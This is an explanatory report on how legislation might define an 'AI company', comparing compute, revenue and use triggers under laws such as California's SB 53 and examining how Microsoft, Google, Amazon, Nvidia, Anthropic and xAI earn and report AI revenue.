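# What counts as an AI company when Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia also build AI

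## Why a law aimed at AI companies needs a definition

In everyday speech, an AI company is one that builds artificial intelligence or makes its money from it. Legislators in the United States and Europe have begun to write laws for such companies, mostly about safety, and some in Washington now want the government to take a share of their stock. The everyday meaning is little help in drafting these laws. A rule that applied to "AI companies" without defining them would plainly cover Anthropic, which does almost nothing except build and sell AI models. It is less clear how the rule would apply to Amazon, which runs an online shop and a delivery network, rents out computing power, designs chips and trains its own AI models. The rule could cover all of Amazon, only the part that works on AI, or none of it, on the argument that Amazon is mainly a retailer.

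Anthropic and OpenAI are specialist AI developers, whose business is almost entirely building and selling models. Integrated platforms, large companies that build or supply AI as one part of a wider business, are harder to classify. The main ones are Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia.

The legal meaning of "AI company" can differ greatly from the everyday one. Fortune (2026) described Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a public stake in AI as covering OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, applies to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from listed activities, including AI data centres and the chips inside them.

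*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a category of product without being able to tell which products belong to it. When a law is vague, companies unsure whether it covers them may take on unnecessary duties or overlook required ones, and courts have to settle the resulting disputes.

### The layers of AI supply

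AI reaches its users through a chain of suppliers, and a law could apply to any part of it. The chain starts with chips that can do enormous numbers of calculations in parallel. Data centres hold thousands of these chips, and cloud companies rent out the computing power. Developers use that power and large collections of text, images and other data to train foundation models, which learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The chain ends with the products people use, such as chatbots and coding assistants.

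In *Big techs' AI empire*, the economists Gambacorta and Shreeti count training data as a separate layer, making five in total, and find that the big technology companies are active in all of them. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, reports that many of the largest AI firms, especially the American and Chinese ones, move into more layers as they grow (BIS, 2026).

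The number of AI companies depends almost entirely on which layers of the industry count. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) includes producers in all five layers and identifies 1,246 firms across 32 economies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) considers only developers of the most advanced systems and puts the American total at five to ten. Both counts are correct, so a legislator who writes "AI company" without naming a layer leaves open a range about that wide. A rule about chips would apply first to Nvidia, and a rule about models to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A rule about products could reach a small software firm that has never trained a model.

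### Trigger, duty-bearer and coverage

After choosing a layer, lawmakers still have three decisions to make, which people tend to treat as one in public debate. The first is the trigger, the fact that brings a company under the law, such as a revenue figure or the training of a certain model. The second is the duty-bearer, the legal person who must then file the report, pay the tax or hand over the shares. The third is coverage, which is how much of that person's business the duty applies to.

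A law aimed at AI companies must specify which legal person it binds, because a large business is rarely just one. Usually a parent company controls subsidiaries, often by owning most or all of their voting shares, and each subsidiary can sign contracts, own property and owe taxes in its own name. Lawyers call companies in the same group "affiliates". California's SB 53, a 2025 safety statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another. Two subsidiaries of one parent are therefore affiliates, even if neither owns a share in the other. The statute does not define "control", so it is arguable whether a large minority investor counts as an affiliate.

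SB 53 also shows that what triggers a law can be very different from what the law covers. Its main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The statute defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

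A model's training compute is the number of operations used to train it. Training is a very long series of additions and multiplications that adjust the model's internal numbers, and engineers count these as floating-point operations, or FLOP. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The figure 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros.

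If a small Amazon subsidiary with no customers or revenue trained a model above that threshold, it would still count as large, because the $500 million test includes all of Amazon's revenue, even from groceries. The subsidiary would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks from its frontier models and report serious incidents involving them, but these duties would not extend to Amazon's warehouses.

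A law can also have a narrow trigger and a broad duty. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a statute that would apply to any developer that had trained even one model above 10^26 operations, and would govern that developer's risky activities in general. These could include how it screens staff who might sabotage its systems or how it guards a secret training method, neither of which is a property of a particular model. The two designs would probably affect a specialist developer in much the same way, but for an integrated platform the difference in coverage could amount to most of the company.

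### Entity, model and use

The conditions that trigger a law aimed at AI companies fall into three types: those based on the company itself, those based on what it has built, and those based on how somebody uses what it has built.

An entity trigger is based on a fact about the company, such as its revenue, headcount or spending. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, gives the example of American banking law, under which the Federal Reserve more closely supervises banks with $250 billion or more in assets. Ball and Ramakrishnan want a similar trigger for AI, based on a company's yearly spending on AI development.

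A model trigger applies a law based on a fact about the model, which in practice has nearly always been its training compute. California and New York both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25, above which it presumes that a model poses "systemic risk".

A use trigger depends on what somebody does with AI, regardless of who made it. Texas's HB 1709, a bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have imposed requirements for risk plans and impact assessments on developers, distributors and users of AI systems that make decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to things such as jobs, banking and insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan, critics of the bill, read its definition of a decision so broadly that a firm advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.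 Even on a narrower reading, this kind of trigger does not single out AI companies. It would cover Amazon when it uses AI to hire people, just as it would cover a bank or a hospital that did the same.

All of these triggers are proxies. If a law covered "any company whose model might cause a catastrophe", nobody would know which companies that meant, so a legislature chooses something measurable that tends to accompany the danger. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that no research finding singles out 10^26 operations as the point where models become dangerous. Supporters of the figure mostly defended it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

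That proxy soon became less reliable. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and from extra computing time spent on each question after training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also cites the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw data, as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong.

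Entity triggers are also proxies. High spending suggests that a company is working on the most advanced systems, though it might be spending the money badly. High revenue suggests that a company can afford to comply or to pay.

### Why the purpose decides

How well a proxy works depends on what it stands in for, and laws about AI companies have at least three aims. SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For that purpose, the relevant companies are those that train and hold dangerous models, whether or not they make money. Amazon's retail business and most of Nvidia's chip sales are irrelevant to that aim.

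If the worry is market power, a company with a strong hold over an input to AI would matter to a competition authority even if it had never trained a model. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that three cloud providers had 74 per cent of the world cloud market in 2023, and that Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. A definition based on formal ownership may also miss some ties between companies. An OECD roundtable in December 2025, summarised in OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, discussed minority shareholdings, partnerships and long-term commitments alongside full mergers as ways of linking the layers of the AI supply chain.

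A law meant to capture windfall profits has to cover the companies that earn them, and these may not be the companies that create the danger. A chip supplier can earn a great deal from the AI boom while its customers, the developers, are still spending more than they take in. If a tax bill borrowed SB 53's definition, it would exempt any company that sold chips or rented out data centres without training a frontier model itself. A safety law that used a profit test would miss a reckless laboratory that was losing money. So no single definition of an AI company is correct for all three purposes, and one that works well in its own statute may work badly if copied into another.

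*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly recommends first choosing the threshold that matches the rule's intent, then adjusting it for practical problems. It advises against ordinary company-level tests for foundation models, partly because they may not distinguish between "the entire business and the AI-specific subset". The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) agrees that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, are preferable for now.

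The California working group disagrees with Ball and Ramakrishnan less than it seems. The working group objects to generic measures such as headcount, which ignore what is peculiar to AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose measuring spending on AI development specifically, so a supermarket chain with huge revenue and a small AI team would not be covered. There is still a dispute over whether spending or compute better identifies the leading developers, and the o1 episode supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's case against relying on compute alone.

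### Four questions for any definition

Candidate definitions can be compared by asking whom each one covers, whether anyone can measure the fact it depends on, how companies might reorganise in response, and whether it fits the law's purpose.

A definition can be over-inclusive, covering companies the law has no reason to reach, or under-inclusive, missing companies it should reach. A test based only on revenue can be both. The California working group warns that such tests could cover established companies that are merely trying out AI and miss small but influential developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek.

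A fixed compute threshold tends to cover too many models as computing gets cheaper. Sexton, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, reports that only a handful of models had probably passed 10^26 operations by mid-2025, and that 239 are projected to have done so by 2030. Sexton also notes that rules about models miss products such as OpenAI's Codex, which let a model operate a computer, because these products are systems built around models.

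A law can combine a compute threshold with a second test to cover either more models or fewer. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, did each at different stages. The May 2024 version covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* could be expected to perform as well as one that was, so it could include efficient models that used less compute. The final text required more than 10^26 operations *and* a training cost above $100 million, which excluded models that had become cheap to train.

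Training compute is harder to measure than it may seem. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computing that generates artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers restart from an earlier point. Timing also matters, because a developer can estimate compute before training begins but can count a model's users only after release, too late for any duty about how to train it. Someone outside the company should also be able to check the answer. The California working group cites an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope, and widespread "null compliance" followed.

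California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider how early and how easily a company can tell that the definitions cover it, and how well that can be verified. It took public comments until June 2026. Regular revision matters because a measure can stop being useful. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Officials repeatedly raised the threshold as ordinary computers caught up, but the measure itself eventually became useless, and the controls were ineffective for several years.

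Companies may reorganise in response to a legal definition. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on AI regulation in 2023, recall that when American financial institutions had to report transactions above $10,000, many people and businesses split large payments into smaller ones. An AI developer could similarly try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that so few companies work at the frontier that this would be obvious, and that courts and regulators already have ways to treat a group as one business. Their reply is persuasive for a specialist developer but less so for an integrated platform, which moves staff, chips and contracts between subsidiaries all the time for ordinary reasons. A transfer meant to escape a law would be harder to spot among these.

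A definition that is easy to measure and hard to avoid, such as one based on headcount, can still fail to serve a law's purpose. The California working group observed in 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had relatively few employees, so a safety law that exempted companies with small headcounts might have exempted the developers it was written for.

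## How Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia build and sell AI

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia all train AI models and design chips to run them, but they make their money in different ways. Nvidia sells chips, Google mostly sells advertising, Amazon runs shops and rents out computing power, and Microsoft sells business software and, increasingly, rents out computing power too.

None of the four companies reports AI as a separate business. American accounting standards require a listed company to divide its results into segments that match how its top managers run it. If the managers put AI into every product, its AI revenue will be spread across all its segments. The standards don't define AI revenue, so executives who quote a figure for it decide for themselves what to include.

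### Microsoft

Microsoft told investors in its annual report for the year to June 2026 that its AI offerings "span every layer of the technology stack". That is a fair description, since the company trains models, sells other developers' models alongside its own, builds AI into its office software and rents computers to others for training their own models.

Microsoft's in-house models are called MAI. On an earnings call in April 2026, Microsoft (2026) presented a speech-to-text model and an image generator, which was already producing pictures in Bing and PowerPoint. By October, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), there were also MAI models for writing code and finding security flaws, and a separate model for structured decisions had attracted over 4,000 customers in its first month. Engineers had also just finished pre-training MAI-Base-2, the basis for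 the next group of models. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, wants the company's models to match the leading ones within three to six months of their release, at a fraction of the training cost. Microsoft is therefore a model developer in any ordinary sense, but because it aims to follow the leading models with much less spending on training, a law based on training compute might treat it more lightly than one based on what its models can do.

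Microsoft also sells access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others through Foundry, a platform on which customers build their own AI applications. Foundry had more than 120,000 customers in October and its revenue had more than tripled in a year, though Nadella did not say what the revenue was. Customers switch between suppliers, as Unilever did when it replaced a leading developer's model in one of its systems with an MAI model trained on records of how the system had worked.

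Most office workers encounter Microsoft's AI as Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Excel and other programs. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, had over 20 million paid seats in April. About 90 per cent of Copilot queries use an automatic mode that picks a model for each task, so subscribers are not buying any particular model. Some customers buy Copilot separately, while others get it in E7, a package that also includes office software, security tools and a system for managing AI agents.

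Microsoft also uses AI in products that few people would call AI products. More than 10 million members use LinkedIn's AI job search every day, and Microsoft's medical software automated 30 million patient encounters in the three months to September. A definition that covered every product containing AI would include most of what Microsoft sells.

All of this runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Azure uses chips from Nvidia and AMD as well as two that Microsoft designed, the Maia chip for AI and the Cobalt processor for general work. In each of the first two quarters of 2026, Microsoft added about a gigawatt of data centre capacity, measured by the electrical power the centres can use. It opened another 24 data centres in the third quarter. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* that capital spending in that quarter was $45.2 billion. About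 three-quarters of it went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors.

Nadella describes these machines as a "fungible fleet", meaning that Microsoft can move capacity between rented computing, Foundry and Copilot as demand changes. In the September quarter, engineers made the AI chips run more efficiently, and the company gave the spare capacity to Foundry. This flexibility is good for Microsoft, but it makes the company's AI assets hard to separate from its other assets, because the same building may run a bank's database in the morning and Copilot in the afternoon.

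Until the middle of 2026 the company had three segments, and the Copilot name appeared in all of them. Microsoft 365 Copilot belonged to the productivity segment and GitHub's coding assistant to the cloud segment, while the Copilot for consumers sat under search advertising. In September, Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors, replaced the three segments with two, Agents and Infra and Devices and Consumer. It also restated the previous year's revenue along the new lines:

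| Microsoft business line | Revenue, year to June 2026 | Examples of AI in it |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | $101.9 billion | Foundry, computing for AI developers |
| Microsoft 365 cloud | $100.3 billion | Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot, Security Copilot |
| Productivity and server licensing | $37.3 billion | Little; mostly software that customers run themselves |
| Search and advertising | $24.8 billion | AI in Bing |
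| Xbox | $21.8 billion | Little |
| Industry solutions | $20.3 billion | Hiring assistants, medical note-taking |
| Windows and devices | $17.1 billion | AI features on personal computers |
| Support and consulting | $8.3 billion | Help with installing AI systems |

Microsoft's Agents and Infra segment made up $268 billion of the company's $332 billion in revenue for the year, or 81 per cent. "Agents" are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, but the segment also includes ordinary email and office subscriptions, server software licences and a consulting arm, so its share of revenue doesn't mean that most of Microsoft is now an AI business. In the quarter to September 2026, the segment brought in $76.8 billion, against $15.5 billion for Devices and Consumer, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results.

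Microsoft redrew Azure at the same time. It moved GitHub's cloud services and Security Copilot into the Microsoft 365 line and its healthcare services into Industry solutions. This lowered Azure's growth figure for the June quarter only slightly, from 43 to 42 per cent. But the new boundary could matter under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on large platforms it calls gatekeepers. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure*, observed that the slimmer Azure is close to what the Act would cover, and in June the European Commission had taken the preliminary view that Azure should be a gatekeeper. The timing doesn't prove a connection, and Nadella gave another reason, that AI is "blurring the boundaries between our products". Whatever the reason, Microsoft moved several AI products from one business line to another without selling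 anything or changing who ran on whose servers.

Microsoft has given one overall figure for AI. In April, Nadella put the annual run rate of its "AI business" above $37 billion, up 123 per cent in a year. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to twelve months, so this was a little over $9 billion a quarter, or about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total revenue at the time. The list of financial measures that Microsoft published in September defines Azure revenue and Microsoft 365 revenue but not AI revenue. Outsiders can't tell whether the $37 billion includes the full price of a package like E7 or only part of it. In their prepared remarks in October, Nadella and the finance chief, Amy Hood, gave no new total.

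Microsoft's October filing may be more informative. It shows that OpenAI, in which Microsoft has a large stake, supplied $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the September quarter, about 11 per cent of the total. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, noted that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices. At that pace OpenAI alone would bring in $40 billion a year, more than Microsoft's whole AI business had in April. It isn't clear how far the two figures overlap, but a large part of Microsoft's AI revenue plainly comes from one customer. In September, eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed* (2026) had pointed out that the new Azure figures did not show how much revenue came from OpenAI and similar customers, or how profitable Azure is. The October filing partly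 answers the first question.

### Google

Google belongs to Alphabet, a holding company that publishes the group's accounts. Google relies on its own models far more than Microsoft does. Its research arm, Google DeepMind, trains the Gemini models, which can work with text, images, sound and video. Google puts Gemini into Search, Gmail, Android phones and a chatbot also called Gemini.

Google Cloud sells access to Gemini and to models for images, video, speech and music. In October 2025 Google described itself as the only cloud provider with "our own leading generative AI models". Amazon and Microsoft also sell their own models, so the claim is true only if those models are not "leading". Google has also designed AI chips, called tensor processing units, for about a decade. It uses them to train Gemini and rents them to other companies, including some of Gemini's competitors. Nine of the top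 ten AI laboratories were using Google Cloud in late 2025.

Alphabet divides its revenue among three segments. Google Services is by far the largest and contains Search, YouTube, Android and consumer subscriptions. Google Cloud sells computing and software to organisations, and Other Bets holds younger businesses such as Waymo, whose driverless taxis depend on AI. Alphabet earns money from Gemini in at least two segments. It counts monthly subscriptions to the better version of the chatbot under Google Services, and fees from companies that use the same model in their own software under Google Cloud.

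Advertising is the hardest part to classify. Google Search now answers many questions with text that Gemini writes, either in a summary above the links (AI Overviews) or in a longer conversation (AI Mode). The user pays nothing for these answers, and Google earns its money from the advertisements around them. Revenue from Search rose by 17 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and YouTube's advertising revenue by 13 per cent, according to *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, gave AI much of the credit. It makes sense to count some of Search's revenue as AI revenue, since Gemini now writes part of the product. But it would be wrong to count all of it, or even all of the growth, because Search was growing well before these features existed.

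Cloud revenue is a better guide to what Google earns by selling AI directly. It grew by 82 per cent in the same quarter, which Pichai put down to demand for AI infrastructure and AI products. Google Cloud had taken in $13.6 billion a year earlier, so its revenue must have been close to $25 billion, out of roughly $120 billion for Alphabet as a whole. But that figure also includes storage, databases and office software. Over 70 per cent of Google Cloud's existing customers were using its AI products by late 2025, usually alongside something else. Google reported that revenue from products built on its generative models more than tripled in the third quarter of 2025, but gave no dollar amount.

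Alphabet discloses more about some of the costs. Its accounts have a separate category, "Alphabet-level activities", for spending that it does not charge to any of its three segments. This includes the cost of developing its general AI models, along with philanthropy, some legal fines and head office costs. These activities lost $10.5 billion in 2024. Alphabet therefore reports part of the cost of building Gemini outside the segments, but includes Gemini's revenue in the segments' results without listing it separately. Readers can't work out Alphabet's total AI spending from the $10.5 billion, because the company doesn't publish the AI share of it and the segments also pay for a good deal of AI computing.

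Unlike Alphabet, Microsoft spreads shared AI research costs across its segments. On the April call, Hood attributed rising costs in all three of the segments it then had partly to shared research spending, much of it on AI, so Xbox and Windows were in effect paying for some of that research. If a legislature taxed the profits of each company's most AI-heavy segment, Google Cloud would look more profitable than it is, because Alphabet books part of the cost of its models elsewhere, while Microsoft's equivalent segment would include at least some of its model costs. Neither method is improper, since both follow from how the companies' managers run the business.

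### Amazon

Amazon trains a family of models called Nova, which it launched in December 2024. Most of its AI sales, though, come from renting out computers and other developers' models through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Customers of AWS's Bedrock service can use Nova, Anthropic's Claude or models from several other developers, and pay Amazon for what they use. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic.

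AWS also designs its own chips, Trainium for training and running AI models and Graviton for general-purpose computing. In October 2025 Amazon opened a group of data centres with nearly 500,000 Trainium chips for use by Anthropic, a specialist developer. Amazon also sells Anthropic's models to others and competes with Anthropic through Nova.

In its retail business, Amazon uses AI to recommend products, plan deliveries and guide warehouse robots. AI also powers the voice assistant Alexa and a shopping assistant, Rufus, which is free to shoppers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2025 that Rufus was on course to produce more than $10 billion a year in extra sales. That money comes from product purchases, and Amazon reports it as retail revenue. If it counted as AI revenue because the sales would not have happened without the assistant, a supermarket with a good recommendation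 system would have AI revenue too.

Amazon's segments are of little help in separating these activities. Two of the three, North America and International, are divisions by geography and contain the shops, the advertising and the Prime subscriptions. The third is AWS. For 2025 Amazon reported these sales:

| Amazon segment | Sales in 2025 |
|---|---|
| North America | $426.3 billion |
| International | $161.9 billion |
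| AWS | $128.7 billion |

AWS made 18 per cent of Amazon's sales but more than half of its operating profit, so the size of Amazon's AI-related business depends a good deal on whether a law measures sales or profit. AWS also mixes AI with other services. It was a large business long before generative AI and still hosts websites, company records and video streaming.

Amazon has disclosed parts of its AI revenue. In 2025 Jassy said AWS's AI business had a run rate of several billion dollars and was growing by more than 100 per cent a year. In February 2026 he put the run rate of Amazon's chip business above $10 billion. The chip figure covers both Trainium and Graviton, which mostly does ordinary computing, and excludes revenue from the AI work that AWS customers do on Nvidia's chips.

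### Nvidia

Nvidia depends on AI for a larger share of its revenue than the other three do. It took in $215.9 billion in its financial year to January 2026, and $193.7 billion of that, about nine-tenths, came from products for data centres. Most of these are graphics processors, which Nvidia first developed for video games and which also suit the repetitive arithmetic of AI training. It also sells the networking equipment that lets thousands of processors work as one machine. Its biggest customers are the large cloud companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which all design their own chips to depend less on Nvidia.

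Nvidia also trains models. By 2024, its main family of language models, Nemotron, included one with 340 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It also builds models for robots, driverless cars and biology. Unlike OpenAI or Anthropic, it lets anyone download and use most of its models for free, and it often publishes the training data and methods too. Nvidia has good reason to do this because it makes its money from chips, and people who build on free models need chips to run them. It also charges for some software that helps businesses run AI and has rented out some computing power, but both businesses are small next to its chip sales.

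Few companies have earned more from the AI boom than Nvidia, but it makes very little money from its models. It would barely count as an AI company under a definition based on model sales, though it would qualify under one based only on training large models.

Nvidia reports two segments: Compute and Networking, which holds nearly all of its data-centre business, and Graphics, which covers chips for games and design work. It also breaks down its revenue by market, and data-centre revenue is the closest thing to an AI revenue figure that any of the four companies publishes regularly. The figure is inexact because some data-centre chips go to laboratories that simulate weather or molecules, and some people run AI models at home on gaming cards. Nvidia often can't know how customers use its chips.

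### Anthropic, and what happened to xAI

AI revenue is much easier to identify at a specialist developer such as Anthropic, where it is for practical purposes the same as total revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The figures come from a document Anthropic filed in November before a planned sale of shares to the public.

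Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but $94 billion of this was an accounting charge connected with its financing agreements. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company also returned to an operating loss in that quarter as its growth slowed. A tax on profits would have collected little or nothing from Anthropic, even though its revenue was thirteen times as high as a year before.

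Anthropic had also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months. These payments will become revenue for its suppliers, and some of them will spend part of it on Nvidia chips. Adding up the AI revenue of all these companies would count the same dollar two or three times.

A company that specializes in AI can later become part of a broader business. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build AI models, and it became known for its chatbot, Grok. In March 2025 it bought X, the social network formerly known as Twitter, which Musk also owned. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite internet company, then bought xAI in February 2026. In less than a year, a company that had worked almost entirely on AI became part of a group that earned most of its money from launches and broadband. Anyone measuring xAI's revenue now had to separate it from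 advertising on X and subscriptions to Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, although the changes didn't make Grok any more or less dangerous.

The purchase also changes what a law aimed at xAI would cover. A law giving the government shares in xAI, as Senator Sanders wants, would have to specify whether those shares were in the AI business alone or in all of SpaceX, including its rocket business. SpaceX's launch revenue now counts towards xAI's total under the revenue test in California's SB 53, though it may have counted before the deal, since Musk already controlled both companies.

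The table compares the four integrated platforms with Anthropic.

| Company | Trains large models | Sells models | Supplies computing power | Discloses AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes (MAI) | Yes, its own and others' | Yes | A run rate in April 2026, without a published definition |
| Google (Alphabet) | Yes (Gemini) | Yes, its own and others' | Yes | Growth rates for some products |
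| Amazon | Yes (Nova) | Yes, its own and others' | Yes | Run rates for parts of AWS |
| Nvidia | Yes (Nemotron) | Rarely; gives most away | Yes, mainly by selling chips | No, but data-centre revenue is close |
| Anthropic | Yes (Claude) | Yes, its own | No; buys it | Yes, as nearly all of its revenue |

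## Defining a company by its AI revenue

None of the four integrated platforms publishes a full figure for its AI revenue, so a law that relied on that figure would have to specify how to calculate it. How much this matters depends on which of three quite different revenue tests the law uses, though all three tend to go by the same name.

### Three revenue tests

Let R be a company's total annual revenue and A the part that comes from AI. The law sets either a sum of money, T, or a percentage, s.

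| Test | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | R ≥ T | The size of the company |
| AI revenue | A ≥ T | The size of its AI business |
| AI share | A ÷ R > s | How far the company depends on AI |

The total revenue test is easy to apply because audited accounts report total revenue. But total revenue doesn't measure AI activity, so legislators add a test that does. California, for example, combines its $500 million revenue test with a test of whether the company trains a frontier model. Senator Sanders's bill sets an AI revenue test at $200 million in receipts from listed activities. Tests based on an activity's share of a company's revenue are common in other fields, and one in American financial law sets the threshold at 85 per cent.

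A company can pass the AI revenue test and fail the AI share test, or the reverse. Microsoft's AI business had a run rate of $37 billion in April 2026, which was about 11 per cent of the company's revenue. A start-up that sells only chatbot subscriptions, worth $5 million, has an AI share of 100 per cent. A test that requires a 50 per cent share would include the start-up but not Microsoft.

### Why AI revenue is hard to isolate

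Subscriptions that combine AI with ordinary software are the simplest case. Suppose a company charges $80 a month for office software, $40 for an AI assistant and $90 for both. If its accountants divide the $90 in proportion to the separate prices, the assistant gets a third, or $30. But a customer who already has the software pays only $10 more to add the assistant, so $10 is also a reasonable figure for the AI revenue. If the company stops selling the assistant on its own, the accountants have no separate price to work from.

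An advertiser pays Google a single price for a click, with no separate charge for the AI that helped choose which advertisement to show. Google could turn the AI off for a sample of users and measure how much revenue it lost, but the result would depend on what replaced the AI. AI might account for most of the revenue if the replacement showed advertisements at random, but very little if the replacement was the previous year's ranking software.

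Cloud companies know which machines a customer rents, but often not what the customer does with them. If they counted all income from AI chips as AI revenue, they would include a laboratory's weather simulations run on those chips, but leave out AI models run on ordinary processors and the storage that holds a developer's training data.

A company may earn no revenue from AI it uses internally. Amazon's warehouse robots reduce the cost of delivering a parcel, so their value appears in Amazon's accounts as higher profit on retail sales. A developer that kept its most capable model for its own engineers would have no revenue from that model. A safety law that defined AI companies by their AI revenue would therefore have a serious gap, because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company pays to use it.

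Companies in the same group also charge one another. If one subsidiary owns a model and another uses it to run a search engine, the group might set the yearly fee at $1 billion or $10 billion. The group's total revenue is the same either way, because its consolidated accounts cancel out payments between members. But the first subsidiary's AI revenue is ten times as high at the higher fee, so the law has to specify whether its revenue test applies to the subsidiary or the whole group.

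Government statisticians have run into similar problems. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) is developing a separate set of accounts for AI. Its *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026, explains that existing economic statistics are not detailed enough to fully isolate the effect of AI. The economists Coyle and Poquiz also see significant difficulties in capturing AI's contribution with existing measures, and want more detailed statistics on individual tasks and outcomes.

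### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A platform has $400 billion in revenue from advertising, office software, cloud computing and devices. Its accountants could defend any of three rules for finding the AI part:

- **Separate sales:** count only what the company sells as AI at its own price, such as assistant subscriptions and access to models.
- **Cost:** divide the revenue of each business line in proportion to its costs. If AI makes up 20 per cent of the cost of providing office software, 20 per cent of that revenue is AI revenue.
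- **Dependence:** count all the revenue from any product that could not work in its present form without AI. This includes all the advertising, because AI ranks every advertisement.

| Business line | Total revenue | Separate sales | Cost | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $160 billion | $0 | $16 billion | $160 billion |
| Office software | $100 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion |
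| Cloud computing | $100 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Devices | $40 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$400 billion** | **$30 billion** | **$76 billion** | **$250 billion** |
| **AI share** | | **7.5%** | **19%** | **62.5%** |

Under a 50 per cent share test, the platform is an AI company by the dependence rule but not by the separate-sales or cost rules. A specialist developer with $20 billion in revenue, nearly all of it from AI, is an AI company by all three. A law that used separate sales or cost would therefore cover the specialist but not the platform, even though the platform's AI revenue was larger.

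Suppose the platform buys the specialist. The group then has revenue of $420 billion, of which AI accounts for $50 billion (12 per cent) under the separate sales rule or $96 billion (23 per cent) under the cost rule. If the law tests the group as a whole, it no longer covers the specialist's business, even though that business has not changed. A threshold of $10 billion in AI revenue would have covered both companies before the sale and the group after it, under either rule.

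The real platforms' AI shares of revenue are just as uncertain. Microsoft's is about 11 per cent by its own April figure, but 81 per cent if everything in its Agents and Infra segment counts. Amazon's would be well below half even if all of AWS counted, because AWS made up only 18 per cent of its sales in 2025. Google Cloud brings in about a fifth of Alphabet's revenue, so Alphabet would pass 50 per cent only if a large part of its advertising counted as AI. Only Nvidia would clearly pass a 50 per cent test, since about nine-tenths of its revenue comes from data-centre products. That result might suit a tax on windfall profits, although the tax would miss the other three companies, but it makes little sense for a law about dangerous models.

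### South Korea's thresholds

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has both a total revenue test and an AI revenue test. They help decide which foreign AI businesses must appoint a representative in the country, a duty that applies only to businesses with no address or office there. According to the International Trade Administration, an American government agency, a business may need a representative if it meets any one of these thresholds:

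- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million users a day in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

The duty can also apply to a business that the government has fined for ignoring an order to suspend a service or correct a fault. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* noted that the total revenue and user thresholds resembled those in the country's privacy law, but the AI revenue threshold was new.

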